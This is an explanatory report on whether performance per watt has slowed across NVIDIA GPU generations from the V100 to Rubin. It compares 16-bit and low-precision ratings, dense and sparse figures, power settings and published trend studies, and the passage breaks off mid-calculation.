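# Has performance per watt slowed across NVIDIA GPU generations and TSMC process nodes, and what does that mean for AI compute planning?

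## What does performance per watt measure, and why does AI depend on it?

Performance per watt is the rate at which a computer does arithmetic divided by the electrical power it draws. It allows a fair comparison between processors of different sizes, because a chip that runs twice as fast on twice the power has the same performance per watt. Most modern AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs in data centres, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them.

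A large AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, and a grid connection of that size can take years to get. Where electricity is the limit, the amount of arithmetic per watt determines how much AI computing the site can do.

### Operations, watts and joules

A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and it is measured in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Manufacturers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP per second, and one PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

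Dividing operations per second by watts means dividing by joules per second, and the seconds cancel:

(operations ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = operations ÷ joule

Performance per watt is therefore also the number of operations that one joule pays for. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, does about 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers at a rated power of 700 W:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

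Dividing 989 TFLOP/s by 700 W gives 1.41 TFLOP/s per watt, or about 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Both inputs need some care, because 989 is half the number NVIDIA advertises and 700 W is a maximum that the customer can lower.

### Matrix multiplication and the Tensor Core

A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights and passes the result to the next layer. These tables are matrices, and NVIDIA (2017) described multiplying them as the core of both training a network and inference, which means running the trained network.

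Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns produces a matrix with m × n entries. Each entry takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the total is about 2 × m × n × k operations. For two 4×4 matrices, that is about 128. A single layer of a large language model can need trillions of operations to process a long text, all following the same multiply-and-add pattern.

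NVIDIA built Tensor Cores for matrix multiplication. An ordinary GPU core processes one element at a time, while a Tensor Core multiplies two small matrices and adds a third in a single instruction. Tensor Cores first appeared in the V100, where each one handled 4×4 matrices and completed 64 multiply-and-add pairs, or 128 operations, per clock cycle. The V100 had 640 Tensor Cores running at 1.53 billion cycles per second, and 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion gives the 125 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA advertised. The V100's ordinary cores reached 15.7 TFLOP/s under the same 300 W limit. Part of that eightfold difference came from shorter numbers, since the Tensor Cores took 16-bit inputs and the 15.7 TFLOP/s figure is for 32-bit arithmetic.

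These ratings assume that every Tensor Core is busy in every clock cycle, so a program that has to wait for data from memory will fall short of them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) use such theoretical peaks to compare products consistently across years, but acknowledge that real programs may not reach them.

### Sixteen, eight and four bits

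Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that the computer uses to store each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. A floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent that sets the range and a mantissa that holds the digits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, while BF16 has eight and seven, which gives it a wider range but fewer digits. The H100 offers a similar choice at eight bits (FP8), with one format that has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits and another that has five and two.

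Numbers with fewer bits need less memory and smaller multiplying circuits. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the 8-bit format FP8 halves storage and doubles throughput compared with 16-bit formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Their exception is the B300, a chip from 2025 that runs 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit.

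Rounding errors become large at four bits, so NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, adds scaling factors. Each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit one. The block scale adds half a bit per value, for a total of 4.5 bits, which is why NVIDIA quotes a memory saving of about 1.8 times over FP8 rather than 2. NVIDIA says the accuracy loss relative to FP8 is often less than about 1%, but the loss will vary with the model and the task.

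A 4-bit operation takes less energy than a 16-bit one, so a comparison between chips has to specify the precision. A fixed-precision comparison uses the same number of bits for both chips, while a lowest-precision comparison uses the fewest bits each chip's matrix units support and so counts a new number format as a gain. NVIDIA rated the H100 at about three times the throughput of its predecessor, the A100, when both used 16 bits, and at about six times when the H100 used FP8 and the A100 stayed at 16 bits.

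### Dense and sparse ratings

A chip can save work by skipping the zeros in a matrix, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Since the A100, Tensor Cores have been able to do this when at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, a pattern known as 2:4 sparsity. The chip then does half the multiplications, but NVIDIA doubles its rated throughput by counting the skipped operations as well.

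The H100's two ratings are easy to mix up. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the starred figures are "shown with sparsity" and are half as large without it, which gives the 989 in the calculation above. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI chips, also lists the lower figure. Comparing the H100's starred figure with another chip's dense one would overstate the H100's relative performance by a factor of two.

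Few models can use the sparse rate in practice. Developers must first set half of the weights to zero, which damages the model, and then retrain it to repair the damage. Milder pruning does not make a model run faster on this hardware. *SlideSparse* (2026) points out that when a quarter of the weights are zero, in a 6:8 pattern, the chip falls back to dense arithmetic. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) tested the sparse 4-bit mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which uses a related pattern. This mode ran 1.4 times as fast as the dense mode, compared with a theoretical factor of two, and the pruned models did not recover usable reasoning accuracy within the retraining budget.

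Halving a GPU's advertised throughput does not always give its dense throughput. NVIDIA rates Blackwell at 10 PFLOP/s dense and 20 sparse in NVFP4, but Blackwell Ultra at 15 dense and 20 sparse. For Rubin, the 2026 generation, NVIDIA lists 35 PFLOP/s of dense compute for training and 50 PFLOP/s of "Transformer Engine compute" for inference. Tom's Hardware lists the 50 PFLOP/s figure as sparse.

Rubin's higher rating may be easier to reach in practice than earlier sparse ratings. NVIDIA describes a method in which the chip creates the 2:4 pattern while the model runs, by compressing the intermediate scores of the attention step (where a model weighs parts of its input against one another). Users don't have to prune the weights beforehand, but the method helps only where such compression applies. Rubin's dense rating is 3.5 times Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOP/s and its higher rating is 5 times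 that figure, but only the 3.5 compares two dense ratings.

### Rated power, and where to draw the boundary

The H100's 700 W is its thermal design power (TDP), the rated heat output that engineers use to size a chip's power supply and cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so TDP is also a rough measure of power consumption. NVIDIA lists it as "up to 700W (configurable)", and operators can cap it lower. Actual draw varies with the workload, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that TDP is often about two-thirds of peak draw.

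Even the power rating can be uncertain. For the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, Del Sozzo and colleagues use 1,100 W, which they extrapolated from the specifications of a multi-GPU platform. NVIDIA gives up to 1,400 W for Blackwell Ultra. Using 1,100 W instead of 1,400 W makes the chip's performance per watt 27% higher.

Performance per watt also depends on how much power a chip runs at. NVIDIA sells a 350 W version of the H100 with fewer active units, and reported that it delivered 65% of the 700 W version's performance across ten applications for half the power. That is 1.3 times the performance per watt from the same chip design and manufacturing process. A new generation can therefore look less efficient partly because NVIDIA chose to run it faster.

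The rating also covers only the GPU module, which is the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips beside it. A server typically holds around eight GPUs and adds general-purpose processors (CPUs), network cards and often fans. A rack adds switches and power supplies. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The site adds transformers, cabling and cooling plant. All-in utility power is everything the site draws from the grid per unit of computing equipment.

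A performance-per-watt figure means little unless its boundary is known, because a wider boundary counts more power for the same computation. NVIDIA estimates that power conversion, distribution and cooling consume roughly 30% of a site's electricity before it reaches the GPUs. On that estimate, the H100's 1.41 TFLOP/s per watt at the chip falls to about 0.99 at the site's meter, and lower still when the power used by the CPUs and the network is included.

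For a whole data center, NVIDIA often quotes tokens per second per megawatt instead. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. This measure depends on software and memory speed as well as arithmetic speed.

Suppose a site has a 100 MW connection and no prospect of a larger one. If 70 MW reaches the GPUs, ignoring CPUs and networking, the site can run 100,000 H100s at full power, for about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Buying more of the same chips does not help, because the owner would have to slow or switch off others to power them. Total compute is power multiplied by performance per watt, so with power fixed, only better efficiency can raise it. Eliminating the building's 30% overhead would add just 43%, and could happen only once. Running chips at gentler settings can also help, and NVIDIA advertises that managing power this way fits up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into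 the same power budget. After that, growth depends on replacing the chips with ones that do more computation per joule.

### Foundries, process nodes and NVIDIA's generations

New chips do more computation per joule partly because of better design and partly because of better manufacturing. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design, as TSMC does for NVIDIA. A process node is one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology, which determines how small the transistors (the switches that make up a circuit) can be and how closely they can be packed. TSMC's recent and planned nodes are called N7, N5, N3, N2, A16 and A14. The numbers no longer correspond to a physical length on the chip, so nothing on an N3 chip has to measure three nanometres. Moving a circuit to a newer node generally lets it do the same work with less power.

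| NVIDIA generation | Year | TSMC node |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | 2017 | 12 nm FFN |
| Ampere | 2020 | N7 |
| Hopper | 2022 | 4N |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 4NP |
| Rubin | 2026 | N3P |

The V100 belongs to Volta, the A100 to Ampere and the H100 to Hopper. The table leaves out Turing (2018) and Ada Lovelace (2022), whose data-centre cards are based on desktop and workstation designs. The years up to 2025 are each generation's first release, as given by Del Sozzo and colleagues. NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA has published the process nodes for the generations up to Blackwell Ultra. For Rubin, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives TSMC's 3 nm process, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* names the N3P variant.

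Hopper and Blackwell are made on TSMC's 4N and 4NP nodes, which are both versions of its 5 nm technology tuned for NVIDIA. Wccftech describes 4NP as an optimised 5 nm process. NVIDIA therefore stayed on the same family of nodes from 2022 to 2025, and any gain in efficiency over those years had to come mostly from chip design and number formats. Much of Blackwell's extra speed came from more silicon drawing more power, which does not by itself raise performance per watt. Blackwell joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon) with 208 billion transistors in total, while Hopper has a single die with 80 billion. Blackwell's maximum power is 1,200 W, compared with 700 W for Hopper.

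### Three senses of "slowed"

A slowdown in efficiency gains can mean a smaller improvement per generation or a smaller improvement per year. These can differ because NVIDIA's generations do not arrive at even intervals. The release dates that Epoch AI lists put almost three years between the V100 and the A100, but only 18 months between the H100 and Blackwell's B200. A total gain of G over t years converts to an annualised gain of G^(1/t) − 1, so a threefold gain over three years is 44% a year, and a twofold gain over 18 months is 59% a year. If a company went from the threefold gain to the twofold one, its improvement would have slowed per generation but sped up per year.

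The claim may also be about fixed precision. A chip that doubles its rating only by halving the number of bits has gained nothing at the old precision. A 4-bit format helps a company that serves its models in 4-bit arithmetic but not one that still trains in 16 bits, so the comparison that matters depends on the buyer. Formats can also be shortened only so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and a third would leave 2 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains can continue.

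## How much has each NVIDIA generation gained per watt?

NVIDIA's dense throughput per watt rose about fourfold at 16 bits from the V100 (2017) to Rubin (2026). It rose about 37-fold when each chip uses the shortest floating-point format its Tensor Cores support. Most of this gap opened after 2022. In the latest step, from Blackwell to Rubin, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

The table gives dense throughput in PFLOP/s and performance per watt in TFLOP/s per watt. The power boundary is the GPU module.

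| Chip | Year | TDP | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Per watt, 16-bit | Per watt, 8-bit | Per watt, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 W | 0.125 | – | – | 0.42 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 0.312 | – | – | 0.78 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 0.989 | 1.979 | – | 1.41 | 2.83 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1,200 W | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.33 |
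| B300 (in GB300) | 2025 | 1,400 W | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.71 |
| Rubin, maximum power | 2026 | 2,300 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.74 | 7.61 | 15.22 |
| Rubin, lower setting | 2026 | 1,800 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2.22 | 9.72 | 19.44 |

B200 and GB200 use the same Blackwell silicon at different power limits. The B200 sits on an eight-GPU server board, while a GB200 module joins two Blackwell GPUs to a CPU. The GB200 row is for one of those two GPUs, and the B300 row is for one GPU in the GB300 version.

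### Where the ratings come from

The rows from the V100 to the B200 use NVIDIA's server modules, because the plug-in cards have different power limits. NVIDIA (2017) rated the V100 module at 120 TFLOP/s, and NVIDIA (2019) listed it at 125 TFLOP/s and 300 W. The 2019 datasheet also lists the V100S card at 130 TFLOP/s and 250 W, or 0.52 TFLOP/s per watt. For the A100, the table uses NVIDIA's ratings of 312 TFLOP/s and 400 W, which give a gain per watt of 1.87 times over the V100 module. The gain over the V100S would be 1.5 times.

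NVIDIA publishes the B200's ratings for a board of eight GPUs, and mostly with sparsity. The board's sparse FP8 rating of 72 PFLOP/s equals 9 PFLOP/s per GPU, or 4.5 PFLOP/s dense. The 1,000 W figure is the B200 power that NVIDIA states in its tests of power settings.

The 8-bit and 4-bit ratings and the power limits for the GB200 and GB300 come from NVIDIA's comparison of its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The 16-bit rate of 2.5 PFLOP/s is half the 8-bit rate. It is also consistent with *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), which estimates that Rubin's 16-bit rate of 4 PFLOP/s is about 1.6 times the GB200's.

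Rubin's throughput figures come from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, which labels all its values preliminary. NVIDIA's product page, which now describes the Rubin rack as available, lists the same matrix ratings.

The table leaves out integer formats, which some of these chips also run on their Tensor Cores.

### The gain from one chip to the next

The next table divides each ratio by the one before it. An entry of 1.47 (21%) means the newer chip has 1.47 times the earlier chip's performance per watt, a gain of 21% a year. The annual gains are based on the differences between the calendar years above, and the Rubin figures use 2,300 W. The last column is the lowest-precision comparison.

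| Step | Years | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 3 | 1.87 (23%) | – | – | 1.87 (23%) |
| A100 to H100 | 2 | 1.81 (35%) | – | – | 3.62 (90%) |
| H100 to GB200 | 2 | 1.47 (21%) | 1.47 (21%) | – | 2.95 (72%) |
| GB200 to B300 | 1 | 0.86 (−14%) | 0.86 (−14%) | 1.29 (29%) | 1.29 (29%) |
| B300 to Rubin | 1 | 0.97 (−3%) | 2.13 (113%) | 1.42 (42%) | 1.42 (42%) |
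| GB200 to Rubin | 2 | 0.83 (−9%) | 1.83 (35%) | 1.83 (35%) | 1.83 (35%) |

Over the last two full generations, 8-bit performance per watt grew 1.47 times from the H100 to the GB200, then 1.83 times from the GB200 to Rubin. The H100 delivers 1,979 TFLOP/s at 700 W, or 2.83 TFLOP/s per watt. The GB200 delivers 5,000 TFLOP/s at 1,200 W, or 4.17 TFLOP/s per watt, because throughput grew 2.53 times while power grew 1.71 times. Rubin delivers 17,500 TFLOP/s, which at 2,300 W is 7.61 TFLOP/s per watt. In that step, throughput grew 3.5 times and power grew 1.92 times.

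At 8 bits, the gain per generation went up, but the size of the increase depends on the release dates and the Blackwell chip used. With the 18-month interval from Epoch AI's release dates, the annual rate from Hopper to Blackwell would be about 30% instead of 21%, not far below the 35% for Rubin. Using the B200 to represent Blackwell also brings the two gains closer together, at 1.59x from Hopper to Blackwell and 1.69x from Blackwell to Rubin.

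Improvement slows clearly in the 16-bit column, from 1.87 to 1.81 to 1.47 and then to 0.83 between the GB200 and Rubin. It also slows in the lowest-precision column, from 3.62 to 2.95 to 1.83. Hopper introduced FP8 and Blackwell introduced NVFP4, and each new format doubled the rating on top of the chip's gain at the old precision. Rubin had no such doubling because its shortest format is still four bits.

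Over the nine years, performance per watt grew by a factor of 4.2 in the fixed 16-bit comparison, or 17% a year, and by a factor of 36.5 in the lowest-precision comparison, or 49% a year. Since the H100, the annual rates have been 5% at fixed 16-bit precision and 52% at the lowest precision. Six generations are few data points, and a fit over many chips would better estimate the long-run rate, but no choice of dates or baselines here would make the two comparisons agree.

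### How much power does Rubin use?

Neither NVIDIA's datasheet nor its product page lists a TDP for the Rubin GPU. The closest figure in the datasheet is 1,800 W per GPU, an assumption stated in a footnote to performance projections for a four-GPU board.

Chu and colleagues put the maximum at 2,300 W. They describe 1,800 W and 2,300 W as two default power profiles of the same chip, Max-Q and Max-P. An operator can choose either in software or set any other cap up to 2,300 W. NVIDIA's documentation likewise defines MaxP as the highest GPU power and MaxQ as the setting with the best application performance per watt, but it doesn't give a per-GPU wattage for either.

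Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a different account of the same two numbers. Citing an unofficial source, it reports that NVIDIA first planned for 1,800 W, then raised the rating so that Rubin would clearly outperform a competing AMD chip of about 1,700 W.

The rack's power budget supports the higher figure. NVIDIA uses 227 kW as the TDP of a Vera Rubin rack at MaxP. At 2,300 W each, the rack's 72 GPUs would take 166 kW of that, leaving 61 kW for the 36 CPUs, the switches and everything else. Lowering each GPU to 1,800 W would cut the rack's total by 36 kW, to 191 kW. MaxP would then draw 19% more rack power than MaxQ, close to the 20% that Chu and colleagues give. Both totals also fall within the 190 to 230 kW range in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi. So 2,300 W is very probably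 the final maximum, although the per-GPU number still comes from analysts and suppliers.

The 1,800 W row in the first table overstates Rubin's performance per watt. It removes 500 W but keeps the full 17.5 PFLOP/s, and a chip with a lower power cap generally has to run slower. According to Chu and colleagues, Max-P uses 20% more rack power but raises performance by well under 20%. If the gain is between 0 and 20%, Rubin at 1,800 W would do 14.6 to 17.5 PFLOP/s at FP8, or 8.1 to 9.7 TFLOP/s per watt. That is 1.9 to 2.3 times the GB200's figure at its full 1,200 W.

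Even this range overstates Rubin's advantage, because operators can lower the power of older chips too. According to NVIDIA, the V100's "maximum efficiency mode" delivered up to 80% of the performance at half the power. More recently, NVIDIA tested MaxLPS, a set of power-management techniques for whole data centres, on inference. Performance per watt improved about 1.5 times on GB200 racks and 1.3 to 1.4 times on Vera Rubin racks, though the two tests used different language models, so the results are only roughly comparable. If those improvements carried over to the FP8 ratings, Rubin's advantage with both chips tuned would be about 1.6 to 1.7 times, a little less than the 1.83 times at maximum power.

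Real workloads can need far less power than the TDP. In the MaxLPS test, NVIDIA cut the power set aside for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 kW to 101 kW without reducing the rack's throughput on an inference workload. The 101 kW is less than half the rack's TDP and equals 1.4 kW per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and switches.

NVIDIA's plan for a 100 MW site also assumes that the GPUs stay below their maximum power. The site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW of grid power for each. At their maximum of 2,300 W, the GPUs alone would use 92 MW, leaving only 8 MW for cooling and all other equipment. NVIDIA still counts every chip at its full peak rating, for a total of 700 EFLOP/s of dense FP8 compute. That is 7.0 TFLOP/s per watt of grid power, which is an upper bound because the GPUs could not all reach their peak rating at the same time within that power budget.

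### Why 16-bit arithmetic fell behind

At BF16, Rubin has 1.6 times the GB200's throughput but draws up to 1.92 times the power. It delivers 1.74 TFLOP/s per watt, 17% less than the GB200's 2.08. With an 1,800 W cap, Rubin would deliver at most 7% more per watt than the GB200. The 1,000 W B200 has the highest 16-bit ratio in the table at 2.25 TFLOP/s per watt, above Rubin at either power setting.

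In Rubin, NVIDIA doubled the width of the Tensor Cores for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but, as Chu and colleagues explain, left it unchanged for BF16. They think NVIDIA is betting that most training and inference will move to the shorter formats.

A site with 70 MW available to its GPUs would have about 146 EFLOP/s of BF16 compute if filled with GB200s, and 122 EFLOP/s if filled with Rubin GPUs running at maximum power. At FP8, switching from GB200 to Rubin would raise the site's compute from 292 EFLOP/s to 533. A laboratory that still trains in BF16 would get faster individual chips from Rubin and need fewer of them, but its power-limited site would have less total compute.

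The fourfold BF16 improvement mentioned in some coverage of Rubin does not contradict this, because it is for computing exponentials, a different operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin's BF16 exponential throughput at four times Blackwell's and twice Blackwell Ultra's, and SemiAnalysis also reports the doubling over Blackwell Ultra. A language model's attention step uses exponentials in softmax, the function that turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. Special function units compute them, outside the Tensor Cores.

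The two rates also differ by a factor of 500. NVIDIA rates Blackwell at 5 trillion exponentials a second and 2,500 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second. Faster exponentials can keep softmax from delaying the Tensor Cores, which may well improve real inference speed, but they don't raise the peak BF16 matrix multiplication rate of 4 PFLOP/s.

### What Blackwell Ultra gave up

The B300 shows the same preference for short formats on a smaller scale. NVIDIA kept the process node and the transistor count of the earlier Blackwell chip and changed what the silicon was good at. These are NVIDIA's figures for boards with eight GPUs:

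| Format | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point, dense | 72 PFLOP/s | 108 PFLOP/s |
| 8-bit floating point, dense | 36 PFLOP/s | 36 PFLOP/s |
| 16-bit floating point, dense | 18 PFLOP/s | 18 PFLOP/s |
| 8-bit integer, sparse | 72 POP/s | 3 POP/s |
| 64-bit floating point | 296 TFLOP/s | 10 TFLOP/s |

(POP/s is the integer counterpart of PFLOP/s.) Four-bit throughput rose by half. Eight-bit integer throughput, which some compressed models rely on, fell by a factor of 24, and 64-bit throughput, which many scientific simulations need, fell by a factor of about 30. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* presents this as a trade-off and adds that the chip's TDP rose by 200 W.

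Those extra 200 W made the B300 less efficient even at precisions where its speed stayed the same. In the GB300 version, performance per watt fell 14% at both 8 and 16 bits and rose 29% at 4 bits. The eight-GPU version has slightly lower ratings. If it draws 1,100 W, the lower figure Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated, its performance per watt would still be 9% below the B200's at 8 bits and 36% above it at 4 bits.

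Rubin restored some of the 64-bit arithmetic but little of the 8-bit integer rate. For ordinary 64-bit operations, NVIDIA lists 34 TFLOP/s for Hopper, 40 for Blackwell and 33 for Rubin. TDP grew from 700 W for Hopper to 2,300 W for Rubin, so throughput per watt on these operations fell by about 70%. NVIDIA compensates by emulating 64-bit matrix multiplication with several passes over the low-precision Tensor Cores. With emulation, Rubin reaches 200 TFLOP/s against Hopper's 67, which nearly keeps pace with the rise in power. Emulation helps only with matrix multiplication, so the 70% drop still applies to simulations that spend their time on other 64-bit operations.

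### Rubin's 35 and 50 PFLOP/s

The tables above use the lower of Rubin's two NVFP4 ratings because NVIDIA's datasheet lists the 35 PFLOP/s training rating as dense and the 50 PFLOP/s inference rating as sparse. The inference rating depends on adaptive compression, which skips values at or near zero while the model runs.

NVIDIA gave more detail in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a processor design conference. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the method covers the feed-forward layers as well as attention, and that operators switch it on with a flag in the inference software. NVIDIA also showed benchmark results in which the sparse mode was about as accurate as the dense mode.

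A model whose data contains many zeros can approach 50 PFLOP/s, while one with few will stay closer to 35. Chu and colleagues expect developers to use this feature far more than the older kind of sparsity because it needs so little work. They also report that many engineers doubt it will perform well, and think it "very possible" that the 50 PFLOP/s is "purely marketing".

At 2,300 W, the inference rating would give Rubin 21.7 TFLOP/s per watt instead of 15.2. The gain over the GB200's dense 8.33 would then be 2.6 times instead of 1.83. NVIDIA makes a similar mixed comparison in one efficiency chart in its Rubin datasheet. According to a footnote, the Rubin system ran sparse NVFP4 and the B200 system ran dense NVFP4. A buyer might reasonably compare the best mode of each chip if the compressed model is accurate enough for the job.

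### From 300 W to 2,300 W

TDP rose at every step in the table, from 300 W for the V100 to 400, 700, 1,200, 1,400 and then 2,300 W. That is a 7.7-fold increase in nine years, or about 25% a year.

Much of the apparent gain in chip speed comes from this extra power. Rubin's 16-bit throughput is 32 times the V100's, with a factor of 7.7 from more watts and 4.2 from more work per watt. Power has contributed an even larger share since the H100, with 16-bit throughput rising by a factor of 4.0, power by 3.3 and efficiency by only 1.23. At the lowest precision, efficiency contributed more than power. Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s is 280 times the V100's rating, and efficiency accounts for a factor of 36.5.

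The source of the extra heat has changed too. Blackwell's higher TDP came with a second die, and the GB200's 600 W per die is less than the H100's 700 W. Rubin also has two compute dies, but dividing the module's 2,300 W between them gives 1,150 W each. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's clock speed at 2.38 GHz, up from 1.90 GHz for Blackwell.

TDP includes power that isn't used for arithmetic, such as power for the memory stacks and the links between chips. NVIDIA expanded both for Rubin. The datasheet lists 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read its memory), compared with 8 TB/s for Blackwell. NVIDIA has since lowered the Rubin figure to 19.2 TB/s on its product page. In February, Chu and colleagues expected a reduction like this because memory makers were struggling to reach the speed NVIDIA wanted.

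With the lower figure, memory bandwidth per watt has risen from 3.0 GB/s for the V100 to 4.8 for the H100, 6.7 for the GB200 and 8.3 for Rubin. It dipped to 5.7 for the B300, which uses more power than the GB200 but has the same bandwidth. The 1.25-times gain from the GB200 to Rubin is smaller than the gain in 8-bit arithmetic, but it helps at every precision, and a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory will benefit more from it than from a higher Tensor Core rating.

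### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

NVIDIA's next two generations are still plans, and the information below dates from March 2026 or earlier. heise online's *Kyber Rack* reports that Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027 as an improved version of the existing architecture, much as Blackwell Ultra was. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes a Rubin Ultra package with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory. A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 of these packages.

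Only an older announcement has enough numbers to estimate Rubin Ultra's performance per watt. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, NVIDIA said in 2025 that a Rubin Ultra rack would provide 5 EFLOP/s for FP8 training and use 600 kW, or 8.3 TFLOP/s per watt for the whole rack. A Vera Rubin rack does 1.26 EFLOP/s at FP8 on 227 kW, or 5.6 TFLOP/s per watt, also for the whole rack. The plan implies a gain of about 1.5 times in roughly a year. Both Rubin Ultra numbers are round figures from early in the product's development, and Rubin's memory speed and reported power changed several times before it shipped.

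The name "NVL576" in that announcement has also been used for two different systems. In 2025 NVIDIA counted individual dies, so the name meant one rack with 144 packages of four dies each. SemiAnalysis (2026) uses it for a system that spans several racks, so the 600 kW figure does not apply to that larger system.

Feynman is due in 2028. According to Jon Peddie Research, it would be the first NVIDIA generation to stack GPU dies on top of one another, and it would also move to custom high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's A16 node. Its performance per watt can't be estimated until NVIDIA publishes its throughput and TDP.

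## Do studies of long-run trends show a slowdown?

Published estimates of long-run growth in performance per watt range from about 19% to 55% a year. Each estimate gives a single rate for its whole period, so none can show a slowdown. NVIDIA's ratings since 2017 suggest that growth in 16-bit performance per watt slowed sharply after the H100, but six chips are too few to rule out chance.

### Five estimates

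Del Sozzo and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group found the fastest growth. Their data covers 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. For one analysis, they kept only the top performer of each year, 18 chips in all, and divided each chip's peak 16-bit throughput by its TDP. Performance per watt grew 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. This matches the growth in throughput (68.7% a year) and TDP (8.6% a year), since 1.687 / 1.086 ≈ 1.55.

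Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a lower rate, 40% a year, for leading AI chips, including GPUs and Google's TPUs. At the time, the most efficient chips for 16-bit matrix arithmetic were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at 1.4.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 whole installations, each among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when it first ran, between January 2019 and March 2025. Their efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Efficiency here is a system's dense throughput divided by the power its site needs, including cooling.

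Older studies found slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years across 43 AI chips, with an interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) found a doubling every three to four years. It covered 1,929 GPUs that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had released since 2000, most of them outside the data-centre market.

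| Study | Sample | Period | Precision | Power | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 18 top NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with 32-bit ratings for early chips | Chip TDP | 55% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | To 2024 | 16-bit | Chip | 40% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Whole site, mostly estimated | 34% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit, without Tensor Cores | Chip TDP | 26% |
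| Sun and colleagues | 1,929 GPUs | 2000–2019 | 32- or 64-bit | Chip TDP | 19–26% |

The newest studies in the table have the highest growth rates, mostly because of differences in method rather than faster growth.

### How Tensor Cores raised the MIT rate

The biggest difference is the treatment of Tensor Cores. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit ratings for those earlier GPUs. From 2017, they used the Tensor Core rating. The V100's Tensor Cores are eight times as fast as its 32-bit cores at the same 300 W, so the switch raises the later values by a factor of about eight, on top of ordinary progress.

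Spread evenly over 18 years, a factor of eight is worth 8^(1/18) ≈ 1.12, or 12% a year. It has a larger effect on a fitted trend line because it falls in the middle of the period. Every chip before the jump pulls the left end of the line down, and every chip after it pulls the right end up. For a series with one chip a year from 2007 to 2025, the extra slope is the sum of (t − t̄) × ln 8 over the years after the jump, divided by the sum of (t − t̄)² over all years, where t̄ is the middle year:

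(45 ÷ 570) × ln 8 ≈ 0.164, and e^0.164 ≈ 1.18

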